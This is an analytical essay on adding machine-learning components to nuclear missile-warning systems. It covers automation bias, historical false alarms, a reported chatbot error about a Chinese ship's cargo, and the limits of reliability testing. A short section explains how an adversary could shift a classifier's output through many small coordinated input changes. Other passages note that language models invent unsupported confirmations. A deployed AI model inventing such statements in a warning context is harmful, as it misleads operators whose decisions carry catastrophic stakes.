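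| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated probability of following advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all these trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may be the reason, though they did not test this. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent, but a difference remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores. The civilians had taken the survey three years earlier, before chatbots were in wide use.

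The figures for rejecting correct advice are less reliable. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals do not fit that description. With five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, 236 cadets would produce about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind, close to the 516 in the table. The totals therefore seem to include trials in which the AI and the cadet agreed. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it was counted as rejecting correct advice. Real aversion was probably much rarer than 44 per cent, and the two groups may have differed.

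Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser, human or AI, had reportedly undergone extensive testing, but in only 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. A certificate is an official statement that testing has been sufficient, so certifying a learned component may make operators less inclined to question it. That is sensible if the tests covered the conditions the operators face. The human check is most needed in conditions the tests left out, and the certificate could weaken it there.

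Some military evidence suggests aversion to AI advice. *Black Box Warfare* studied 2,015 Israeli military personnel who used a replica of a real AI targeting system (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*). They tended to distrust its advice, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, but distrusted it less when the system explained its recommendations. This finding may not apply to missile warning, because rejecting a proposed strike avoids causing harm, while rejecting a missile warning may leave bombers on the ground during an attack.

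Defense One (2026) reports research outside the armed forces, at the US business school Wharton, in which people relied on a language model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, comes closest to the warning task. It reports evidence of automation bias in a survey that put participants in a position like Petrov's, with an AI system to advise them. A survey cannot reproduce the stakes or the training of a real warning centre. The European Leadership Network (2026) has tried a more realistic method, a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. Such tests would be most informative with serving warning officers as participants.

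### The Chinese ship in spring 2026

A recent case, though not a missile warning, shows how a machine's error can get past several people before anyone checks it. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, first reported the case for CNN. The public account rests on anonymous sources. An intelligence report that circulated in the US military during the war with Iran described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began preparing to intercept the ship.

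*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes an episode that, according to one of CNN's four sources, "almost started a war". An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI rewrite this conclusion in the military's usual format for intelligence reports, and circulated the result. By the time officials looked more closely at the evidence, aircraft were in the air and, according to two of the sources, armed personnel were preparing to board.

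CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), it is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. These outlets were repeating CNN's account, so their agreement does not independently confirm it.

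If the account is accurate, the analyst's second use of AI did as much damage as the first. It put a doubtful conclusion into a format that commanders were used to trusting, and nothing in the format showed that a chatbot had identified the cargo. NORAD's line-check messages created a similar problem in 1980, because a corrupted test message had the same format as a real warning. Schuler notes that the Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable but that, according to CNN, no single standard exists for verifying its output.

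People caught the error only after other human checks had failed, although Hart and Goldwater might have concluded that the total system had worked. The analyst was one of those checks, as was every officer who read the report and helped prepare the operation. The officials who finally stopped the operation succeeded because they went back to the underlying intelligence. They also did not have to decide within a missile's flight time.

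### Official promises of human control

Governments have responded to such risks by promising to keep people in control. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear order requires positive human action. Both commitments concern the decision to use nuclear weapons or the execution of that decision, so a warning centre could leave missile identification entirely to software without breaking either.

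The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out, which would cover missile warning. But it stated only one administration's policy and did not specify what the human had to be able to do.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported that month in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Even a written agreement to keep humans "involved" would be a weak requirement, because an officer who approved every warning on the screen would satisfy it.

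People made every decision in June 1980, including those to start the bombers' engines and to call an unnecessary conference, so the events would not have broken any of these promises. The promises usefully rule out a machine that launches weapons by itself, but they do not prevent a person from acting on a machine's false report.

A 2023 political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, addresses the problem more directly. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision that countries should train users to understand the limits of these systems and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is not binding, and people need more than training to overrule a machine.

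### What a person needs in order to disagree

If a machine produces false warnings at a rate *f*, and a person accepts a false warning with probability *a*, false warnings get past that person at a rate of *f* × *a*. About one false warning in 12 would get through at the cadets' acceptance rate of 8.3 per cent, and between one in five and one in six at the civilians' rate of 18.2 per cent. These figures come from an easy task with low stakes, so they do not predict what warning officers would do.

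Human checks also depend on people seeing evidence beyond the machine's conclusion. Someone who sees only that conclusion cannot distinguish a false warning from a real one, unless the conclusion itself looks odd. They will reject real and false warnings at the same rate, so stricter reviewing will cause more missed attacks. The officers of 1980 had direct sensor displays, and Petrov knew that the radars had not confirmed the launches. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, published by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how AI moves sensing and parts of judgement into the system and changes the work left to people. In a warning centre, that could mean replacing the separate displays with one assessment. An officer could still telephone NORAD, as SAC's staff reportedly did on 3 June 1980, but the call would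 help little if nobody there knew how the software had reached its conclusion.

The officer also needs enough time to use the evidence. On 3 June, SAC sent its crews to their aircraft two minutes after the first false display, a minute before NORAD's all-clear. Acting before the check was finished was tolerable only because the crews could shut the engines down again. Faster software could give officers more time to check, but commanders could also use that time to act sooner. More information might not help either. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis.

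Officers also need practice in disagreeing with the warning system, and better machines may give them less of it. The command posts held about four routine display conferences a day in 1979 and about twelve in the first half of 1980, so dismissing a harmless signal was ordinary work. If a learned component filtered out nearly all such signals, officers would have fewer chances to disagree with the system and more reason to trust it. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Simulated false warnings could keep officers in practice, provided the exercises ran on equipment not connected to the live system.

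Finally, an officer who disbelieves a warning must have the authority to act on that belief. Petrov reported a false alarm without being certain that it was one. Investigators later examined his conduct and, he believed, tried to blame him. An officer who expects similar treatment has a reason to pass the next warning up the chain of command and let somebody else reject it. After the June alarms, SAC made disagreement part of the duty officer's job by introducing an instruction to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data under most conditions.

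## Failures that learned components remove and add

In 1980, an officer who compared NORAD's display with the sensor data was checking software that programmers wrote rule by rule. The US military is now looking for software that learns part of the job from examples. Such software could prevent some of the old false warnings, but it would do little about others and could make mistakes that the 427M could not have made.

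### Current projects

The term "AI" covers several kinds of software that would do different jobs in a warning system:

| Component | Input | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal classifier | Measurements of one object | A label, such as "missile" or "not a missile" | Northrop Grumman's software for false missile tracks |
| Anomaly detector | Readings from a sensor, computer or link | A measure of how unusual the readings are | Proposed checks for faulty sensors |
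| Fusion model | Data from several sensors | One combined assessment | The system that DIU has requested |
| Language model | Mostly text | Text | The chatbot behind the false report about a Chinese ship |

Northrop Grumman's classifier, called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, is the public project closest to use in missile warning. A track is a series of sensor readings that the system attributes to one moving object. Sodders (2023) reported in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that Space Force staff tracked more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These figures imply only about five real events a month. That seems low for a period that included the war in Ukraine, so the two figures may count different things.

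The software analyses dozens of features of each track, such as its speed and altitude, and labels the track real or false. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, it removed 80 per cent of the false ones and discarded no real events. Sodders did not report how many of the tracks were real. If the proportion was the same as in daily operations, only about 80 were real, which is too few to show that the software would rarely discard a missile.

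The project's status is unclear. The Space Force expected to accept the software for operations by March 2025, and Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* also gave 2025 as the start of operational use. No public confirmation has followed. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems*, an undated company page, calls the software a "concept" and puts the reduction at 70 per cent.

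Accounts also differ on what happens to a track that the software classifies as false. Sodders wrote that the aim was to show operators fewer false events. But John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, told C4ISRNET, a defence news site, in January 2024 that the software would still show a doubtful track to an operator, who would decide. Hiding tracks could cause officers to miss an attack, a danger that labelling them avoids, though it leaves officers with just as many tracks to look at. The software may do both, hiding the most clearly false tracks and showing the rest.

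The September 2026 request from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) describes a much broader system. The software would have to display results within five seconds of receiving data, with a goal of two seconds, and handle bursts of about five gigabytes a minute. It would also attribute events to particular actors or weapons and update its models of weapons' performance in real time. DIU left open whether alerts would go to an analyst who decides each case, to a person who supervises the software, or into an automated process. Companies must demonstrate their products in an unclassified test environment, and a successful prototype could lead to a production contract without another competition.

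Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, describes the request as part of a wider commercial effort. Northrop Grumman announced a partnership with the AI company Camgian in July 2026, and BAE has teamed up with Scale AI. Both partnerships concern missile defence, in which operators must quickly decide which targets to shoot at. Missile warning uses some of the same sensors but leads to different decisions.

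FORGE, the main replacement for the warning system's ground software, may not involve machine learning. Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win* describes it as a system that will combine data from old and new satellites and, later, from ground radars. Space Operations Command accepted FORGE's data-processing software for one squadron on 23 September 2025. By early 2027, FORGE should support the squadron responsible for round-the-clock missile warning. Neither Sodders's article nor the acceptance announcement from Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, mentions machine learning.

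Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although it is also using AI to protect nuclear command systems from cyberattack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues, however, that AI in intelligence analysis and cyber operations could already influence how leaders interpret a warning, even if the warning system contains no AI.

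### The case for learned components

The best argument for a learned classifier is that dozens of features can combine in too many ways for a programmer to describe every small difference between missiles and harmless events. Agahi suggests that such software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, as satellites already did more simply in 1980.

Satellites that look for wildfires can also mistake sun glint and hot surfaces for fires. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) explains that existing programs look for places hotter than their surroundings, then apply written rules to remove these false detections. Researchers are now training neural networks to use the surrounding scene as well. The study's networks take up less than a megabyte, so they could run on the satellite.

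There are also public measurements for software that finds small, distant objects in infrared images. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection*, tested many detectors on three image collections. They trained each learned detector on one collection and tested it on another. The table compares one of these detectors, SCTransNet, with a filter from 1996 that involves no training:

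| Test images | Detector | Targets detected | False-alarm pixels per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images with complex backgrounds | 1996 filter | 69.7% | 621 |
| Same | SCTransNet, trained on synthetic images | 83.4% | 53 |
| Same | SCTransNet, trained on a different collection | 80.1% | 82 |
| Another collection | 1996 filter | 69.4% | 77 |
| Same | SCTransNet, first training collection | 71.7% | 33 |
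| Same | SCTransNet, second training collection | 73.5% | 71 |

On the real images, the learned detector found more targets and produced about a tenth as many false alarms, although it had trained on other data. Its advantage was much smaller on the other collection. These tests used single images of small objects, so they do not measure how well a warning satellite would detect missiles, but they suggest that a learned detector can outperform written rules even on unfamiliar data.

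Learned software could also look for faults in the warning system itself. Agahi proposes searching sensor readings for unusual patterns that point to broken equipment. This might detect a sensor slowly drifting out of adjustment, even if nobody had written a rule for that fault. But a nuclear attack would also produce unusual readings, and an anomaly detector cannot distinguish an attack from a new kind of fault without other evidence.

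Workload is the more immediate reason for the Space Force's interest. At 6,500 events a month, staff assess more than 200 a day. An 80 per cent reduction would leave about 43 a day, still with about 240 false alarms for every real event. Stengel expects the problem to grow because more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. Without a better filter, the military would have to either hire more staff or raise the detection threshold, which would risk missing faint missiles.

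### The old failures with new software

A filter that performs well on everyday events might not have prevented the best-known false warnings, which came from unusual conditions or from faults outside the sensors:

| Historical failure | Likely effect of a learned component | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked test data, 9 November 1979 and 5 and 6 March 1980 | None, or worse | Simulated attacks may resemble the training data |
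| Corrupted messages, June 1980 | None from a classifier, some reduction from an anomaly detector | The fault arose after the sensor data had been analysed |
| Unusual sunlight, September 1983 | Reduction if the training data cover similar reflections | The signal was real, but very rare |
| Misjudged trajectory: falling rocket body, October 1979 | Reduction | Many objects fall from orbit, so examples are available |
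| Misjudged trajectory: Soviet missile test, 15 March 1980 | Little | The early measurements fitted several impact points |
| Misjudged trajectory: Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Little from a radar classifier, some reduction from software that reads launch notices | The rocket's flight resembled a Trident's |

A learned component could make leaked test data more dangerous. The test data that leaked in November 1979 came from a scenario meant to look like a Soviet attack. Developers who lack data from real attacks will train their software on similar scenarios, and the software may then rate a leaked one as an almost perfect match for an attack. Better recognition of missiles does not help, because the simulated missiles are supposed to be recognisable. The remedy is to keep test data out of the live system, or to give them a mark that no fault can remove. Developers would also struggle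 to create training examples of the November leak, because investigators could not reproduce it.

Even a classifier that labelled everything correctly between the sensors and NORAD's computers would not have prevented the June 1980 error, because the multiplexer inserted the 2s afterwards. An anomaly detector on the outgoing lines might have caught them, since the missile counts were normally all zeros. But a short written rule could do the same by comparing each outgoing message with the data that went into it, and NORAD added such a check in 1980. This rule is easier to test than a learned detector and does not depend on examples of past faults.

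Whether a learned classifier would have rejected the reflected sunlight that caused Oko's false alarm in 1983 depends largely on which features it used. If its training data came from Oko's first two autumns in its operational positions, they might have contained no similar reflection, and a classifier that relied mainly on brightness could then have made the same mistake as the original software. One that gave more weight to movement might have rejected the signal, but so might a written rule like the one the American satellites used.

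Learned software would be most useful for events like that of October 1979, when the Mt. Hebo radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile. Radars have since recorded many such objects, and a classifier could learn how their paths differ from a warhead's. A simpler check would be to compare the object with a catalogue of known satellites and debris. A simpler check would also be possible for the radar that, according to the National Security Archive, picked up "echoes from the moon" in 1960, since astronomers can calculate the moon's position at any time.

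During the Soviet test of March 1980, the first measurements of one missile were compatible with a wide range of impact points. No software can extract information that the measurements do not contain, but a learned component could add information from earlier flights. If every previous missile from the Kuril Islands had been part of an exercise, the software might conclude that this one was too. It would then classify every exercise correctly but mistake a real attack from the same waters for an exercise.

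In the Norwegian case, the useful evidence was a written notice that did not reach the radar crews. A language model that read such notices might have matched this one to the radar track. The kind of system DIU wants, which would combine sensor data with written reports, could plausibly provide this benefit. Someone would still have to send the notice to the right system, and the software would have to avoid matching a real missile to an unrelated notice.

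Most of these failures had simpler remedies than machine learning. Machine learning helps most with the thousands of ordinary false tracks, for which examples are plentiful and rules are hard to write. Filtering these out could still reduce the danger indirectly, by giving officers more time for the few warnings that remain.

### When the data change

The record of ordinary tracks is useful only until distribution shift occurs, meaning that new tracks no longer resemble the old ones. Stengel acknowledged this problem when he said that developers would have to add new foreign weapons to the training scenarios so that the software "knows about it". Until they did, the classifier would have to identify a new missile by its resemblance to older ones.

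The sensors are changing as well. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reports that the Space Force has retired its last two Defense Support Program satellites and is preparing a new warning architecture. It will include many satellites in lower orbits, which are closer to the missiles and move quickly across the ground. Rocket plumes, and the clouds and land behind them, will look different from there. Northrop Grumman based its classifier on archived data from the Space-Based Infrared System, whose satellites fly in other orbits. Its published reductions of 70 or 80 per cent are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on the new satellites' data.

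The infrared tests by Fu and colleagues show how much the choice of training data can matter. On one collection of images, SCTransNet detected 72 or 73 per cent of the targets depending on its training data, but it produced 33 false alarms per million pixels with one training set and 71 with the other. The test images and the type of detector were the same, so the difference came from training, and the detection rate alone would not have revealed it.

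Fu and colleagues also looked for the cause. Any image can be broken down into waves of light and dark, each with a strength and a position. The strengths were similar across the three collections, but the positions, known as phase, differed considerably. The researchers therefore built a detector that simulates variations in phase during training, and report that it outperformed the others. *Understand Before Detect* (2026) describes a model that first learns from written descriptions of infrared scenes and targets. It too outperformed other detectors on collections it had not trained on.

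Developers can thus reduce the effects of distribution shift, at least for the shifts they can test. The three collections contain peacetime images of ordinary scenes. A nuclear war would change the data far more, with hundreds of launches at once, explosions, damaged sensors and perhaps jamming. Written rules could fail in those conditions too, but an engineer can read a rule and ask what it would do with 500 launches. A learned component's behaviour outside its training data is much harder to predict.

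### Training on simulated attacks

Developers have recordings of missile tests and of missiles used in regional wars, but no data from a large nuclear attack, so any training examples of one must be simulated. Radar researchers have measured how well training on simulated data can work for a different task, recognising military vehicles from the air.

Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, trained software on simulated radar images of ten types of vehicle and tested it on real ones. They used two simulators that make different simplifying assumptions, hoping their errors would offset each other. They also varied the background, noise and resolution at random during training. The software identified almost 88 per cent of the real images correctly, compared with about 71 and 55 per cent in two earlier studies.

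That is a considerable improvement, but it still means an error in roughly one image in eight. A person could hardly distinguish the simulated pictures from real ones, so a realistic appearance did not guarantee good training data. Camus and colleagues also describe earlier research that reached almost 95 per cent on a favourable set of test images but only 66 per cent in a slightly harder setting.

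*Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) explains why a better simulator does not fully solve the problem. A detailed simulator is too slow to produce enough examples to cover all the conditions the software may meet. A fast one can produce many more but leaves out physical effects that appear in real measurements.

Simulated data can be better for training than real data from somewhere else. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, SCTransNet found more targets in the real images with complex backgrounds, and produced about a third fewer false alarms, after training on synthetic images than after training on a different collection. A careful simulation of a nuclear attack might likewise prepare software better than recordings of short-range missiles in a regional war.

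These researchers had real images to measure the gap, but nobody can calculate the equivalent of Camus and colleagues' 88 per cent for a large nuclear attack. Developers could train on one simulator and test on an independent one, but both would depend on what their designers believed an attack would look like. Before the 1983 false alarm, Petrov's superiors had trained him to expect hundreds of missiles, and a model trained on simulations based on the same belief might dismiss an attack that began with one.

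### Misplaced confidence

DIU wants a confidence score with each result. Such a score is well calibrated if it matches how often the software is right, so that about 90 of every 100 warnings scored at 90 per cent are real. A high score does not establish that the software is well calibrated. In 1983, the Soviet computer rated a false warning as highly reliable.

A classifier that scores well in a test can still give mostly false warnings in operation. Suppose it correctly labels 99.9 per cent of missiles and mislabels 0.1 per cent of harmless events as missiles. In a test with equal numbers of both, 99.9 per cent of its "missile" labels would be right. In daily operations, with 1,200 harmless events for every missile, it would produce about 1.2 false "missile" labels for each correct one, so only about 45 per cent of those labels would be right.

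Developers can correct the scores if they know how common real missiles are. They can estimate this from records for missile launches in general, but not for a nuclear attack on the United States, because there has never been one. Every warning of such an attack so far has been false, so there is no set of past warnings in which 90 per cent were real. Developers can check a score for "a missile launch" against past launches, but a score for "a nuclear attack" depends on assumptions about the other country's intentions. If the display does not separate the two, an officer may think both are equally well supported.

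### Deliberate deception

An opponent may try to deceive a sensor by hiding a real missile or imitating one. Decoys and jamming are old techniques that also work against written rules. With learned classifiers, an opponent can also alter the result by combining many small changes to the input, each too minor to look suspicious.

Suppose a classifier adds up 36 features with equal weight. If random noise shifts each feature up or down by 0.1, most of the shifts cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.6. An opponent who knows how the classifier uses each feature could shift them all by 0.1 in the same direction and move the total by 3.6. A test with random noise would therefore make the classifier look more resistant to deception than it is.

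Missile warning is harder to deceive than this example suggests. A rocket has to burn fuel and follow a particular path to reach its target, so an opponent cannot freely change its heat or speed. The opponent would also need to know secret software in detail and would have few chances to test the deception without revealing it. A second sensor that relies on different physics would make deception harder still.

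The broader system that DIU has requested would give an opponent more ways to deceive it, because it would process live video and intelligence reports. A false document is easier to produce than a false rocket plume. An opponent might have little reason to fake an attack on a nuclear power, since that could provoke a real response. Repeated minor false alarms are a more plausible tactic, because they could lead officers to distrust the system before an attack.

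### Changes after retraining

New missiles and satellites will require developers to retrain their software. DIU prefers bidders who can automate monitoring and retraining. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* describes a planned interceptor that would refine its guidance by learning continuously from flight and sensor data.

When a programmer changes a written rule, other engineers can usually work out which parts of the program it affects. But retraining a learned component can change how it responds to any input, including types of missile it previously recognised. Suppose an old version makes ten errors on 1,000 recorded launches and a new one makes eight. The new version may have corrected seven of the old errors and introduced five others. If all five involve the same type of missile, the new version could be more dangerous in a crisis involving that type.

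Engineers can look for such changes by running both versions on the same recordings and examining every case where they differ. They can also run the new version alongside the old one for a time before relying on it. Both methods need a fixed version to test. A system that updates itself in real time may behave differently during a crisis from the version testers approved. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that earlier safety reviews assumed systems largely behave as designed and can be tested adequately, and that these assumptions may no longer hold with AI.

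Officers who work with a warning system for years learn which of its warnings to doubt. Petrov's distrust of Oko came partly from this kind of knowledge. Each retraining of a learned component would make some of that knowledge out of date, and the officers might not know which part.

### Invented statements

Language models add a different type of error. They compose text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, which can produce a fluent statement that no source supports. The nearest public example is the 2026 report about a Chinese ship's cargo. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) treats this case as a more serious warning than speculation about rogue AI.

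A language model summarising data for an officer in a warning centre might write that "satellites and radar confirm a launch" when the radar has detected nothing. This would be worse than a wrong label from a classifier, because it would also report a confirmation that had not happened. A template filled in by ordinary software would avoid this error, since it would mention the radar only when the radar had detected something. DIU's request does not specifically ask for a language model, but it does ask for software that can process intelligence reports and show its reasoning.

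### Would a learned system's errors look wrong?

The officers of June 1980 had an advantage that their successors may lack, because the false data looked odd. An argument for caution about AI runs as follows:

1. Officers caught the errors of 1980 partly because the displays looked absurd.
2. Learned systems tend to produce coherent outputs, even when they are wrong.
3. Their errors may therefore be harder to catch.

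The June 1980 errors were easier to recognise because they were absurd, but officers could have rejected them using the sensor data alone, as they did with the realistic scenario of November 1979.

Some learned systems are more likely than others to produce coherent errors. A language model does, because its training rewards plausible text. A fusion model is likely to, because its purpose is to find one explanation for all the data, and it may treat conflicting evidence as noise. A classifier that labels one track at a time is less likely to, because it could label a series of tracks in a way that made no sense as an attack, and an officer would notice. But a classifier with only two possible labels has no label for nonsensical input, so if a faulty computer sent it random numbers, it would still label them "missile" or "not a missile".

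Systems that follow written rules can also produce coherent false alarms, as the Soviet software did in 1983 when it reported a small, orderly attack. It is more useful to compare systems that show officers the separate pieces of evidence with systems that show only a conclusion. Using a learned model to combine sensor data makes showing only a conclusion more attractive, because nobody can read millions of sensor readings in five seconds.

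The conclusion therefore holds if officers have to judge a warning by its appearance, but it is much weaker if they can check the sensors. Suppose a sensor check exposes 95 per cent of false warnings and an odd appearance exposes 80 per cent of the remainder. One false warning in 100 would get past both checks. If every false warning looked plausible, five in 100 would get through. If officers also lost the sensor check, all 100 would. Losing the sensor data would do far more harm than losing the absurd numbers.

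Supporters of learned systems can reply that good design would replace the lost clue. The software could assign low confidence scores to uncertain results, show which data it had used, or abstain (give no answer).

Abstention works well against borderline errors. In the earlier invented example of infrared scores, a single threshold of 2 gave error rates of 2.3 per cent. If the software instead abstained on every score between 1 and 3, both rates would fall to about 0.13 per cent. But it would also pass about 16 per cent of harmless events to a person. At the Space Force's 6,500 events a month, that is about 34 a day, which is probably manageable.

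Flagging scores in a doubtful range works less well against unfamiliar signals. If a rare reflection scored 5, well outside that range, the software would report a missile. Using low confidence scores to catch errors has the same limitation. Developers can add a separate detector for inputs unlike the training data, but a misleading input may closely resemble that data, and a simulation that leaked into the live system would match it almost exactly.

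Source tracing is more promising. In June 1980, officers could suspect the circuit from NORAD because, as Hart and Goldwater found, it had carried all the false indications at SAC and the Pentagon. Tracing would also reveal an invented radar confirmation if somebody followed it back to the radar data. It would not have helped much in 1983, when the warning came from a real satellite that had detected a real signal.

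Little public evidence shows how well these safeguards would work in missile warning. DIU asks for confidence scores and records of sources but does not say how accurate either must be. The published results for Northrop Grumman's classifier give the reduction in false tracks, but not how often its confidence was justified or how it handled unfamiliar objects. People may also trust a system more because it gives reasons for its advice, as the Israeli personnel in the targeting experiment did, and that added trust helps only if the advice is good.

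Timing limits all three safeguards. An officer can follow a trace or take over from software that abstains only if there are minutes to spare. A real attack that differed from the training data could cause the software to abstain on many tracks at once, leaving officers to assess them by hand while the missiles were in flight.

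## What testing can prove about rare failures

An authority certifying a learned component for missile warning would want to know how often it raises false alarms and how often it misses attacks. Testers can measure a common error with a few hundred cases. The false warnings that brought senior officers into emergency calls in 1979 and 1980 were much rarer, and the United States has never suffered a nuclear attack, so it has no real cases for measuring how often a system would miss one.

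### How many serious warnings were real

Hart and Goldwater's counts add up to 3,850 missile display conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, or about 2,570 a year. Only four events in that time led to a threat assessment conference, about 2.7 a year, or 3.3 if we include the doubtful fifth conference on GAO's list.

These rates are rough. The total includes an unknown number of routine conferences about changes to the sensors, and four events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If conferences like those four occur at random, any true rate between about 0.7 and 6.8 a year could plausibly produce four in 18 months. The four may not have been random, since they all fell between October 1979 and June 1980.

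No attack was under way on any of the four occasions. The chance that the next such conference would concern a real attack depends on the yearly chance of an attack, *a*, and the yearly number of false conferences, *f*. If the system detects every real attack, then:

share of conferences that are real = *a* / (*a* + *f*)

Nobody knows *a*, so the table tries three values:

| Assumed chance of an attack in a year | Real conferences, with 2.7 false ones a year | Real conferences, with one false one a decade |
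|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 270 | 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 2,700 | About 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 27,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

A system that produced only one false conference a decade would be a great improvement. But if the chance of an attack were 1 in 1,000 a year, about 99 of every 100 conferences would still be false.

The chance of an attack also changes with events. In a crisis month with a 1 in 100 chance of attack, the system would produce only about 0.2 false conferences, so about one conference in 23 would be real. The same display would be far more credible than in a quiet year. Testing cannot determine the chance of an attack, because it depends on another government's intentions.

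### The rule of three

Testing can put a limit on *f*. Suppose that a component fails with probability *p* on each event. The chance that it handles *n* independent events without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 per cent:

1. (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
2. *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
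3. *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small

Drug researchers also use this result, known as the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, if none of the *n* patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, the upper limit on its risk is 3/*n*.

The rule means that a component with a failure rate above 3/*n* would have less than a 5 per cent chance of producing a clean record. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent probability that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that these two kinds of confidence differ radically, because the second also depends on what the assessor believed before the test.

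Suppose the target is fewer than one false threat assessment conference a decade. At 2,570 events a year, that means fewer than one in about 25,700 events. To show that a system meets this target, testers would need three times as many events without a failure, or about 77,000, which would take 30 years to collect at that rate.

If testers can only wait for events, a busier system would not shorten the trial, because its length depends on the target rate of false conferences per year. The Space Force now tracks about 6,500 potential events a month, so 77,000 would pass in a year. But one false conference a decade would then mean one in 780,000 events, and the test would need 2.3 million events, which again takes 30 years.

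Thirty years is enough only if there are no failures. After a single failure, the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the trial would have to last 47 years. Even a component that caused a false conference every 20 years on average, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 30 years without one.

### What the rule assumes

The rule holds only if the events are independent. If a bank of clouds sets off ten nearly identical signals in an afternoon, a component that handles the first correctly will probably handle the other nine correctly too. If all events came in such groups, 77,000 of them would provide only as much evidence as 7,700 independent events. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes how additional successes may at some point reduce the confidence given by a cautious calculation. This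 can happen when an assessor has little other evidence and cannot rule out that the tests are correlated, because correlation could also explain a long run of successes.

The test events must also resemble those the component will encounter in use. Suppose that one event in 1,000 involves unusual sunlight. A test of 77,000 events would include about 77 of these. Even if the component handled all 77 correctly, its failure rate on such events could still be as high as 3/77, or 4 per cent. That is acceptable while such sunlight remains rare, but if satellites in new orbits encountered it ten times as often, it alone could cause a false warning every year. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing learned components in autonomous systems, therefore estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of situation.

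Testing can show that failures are rare only if someone would notice them when they happened. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a trial with no reported side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. NORAD kept no records of false data from its computers before June 1980, so an absence of reported failures in those years would have proved very little.

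Counting events also leaves out internal faults. The chip that failed in June 1980 altered messages that NORAD sent continuously, whether or not a sensor had detected anything. A classifier could pass a test on 77,000 sensor events while the equipment downstream had an undetected fault of this kind.

### Why very high reliability is out of reach

One false conference a decade, or about one failure in 88,000 hours, is a modest target by aviation standards. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli classed rates between one failure in 1,000 hours and one in 10 million hours as "moderate reliability". They were concerned with systems that must fail even less often, such as flight controls.

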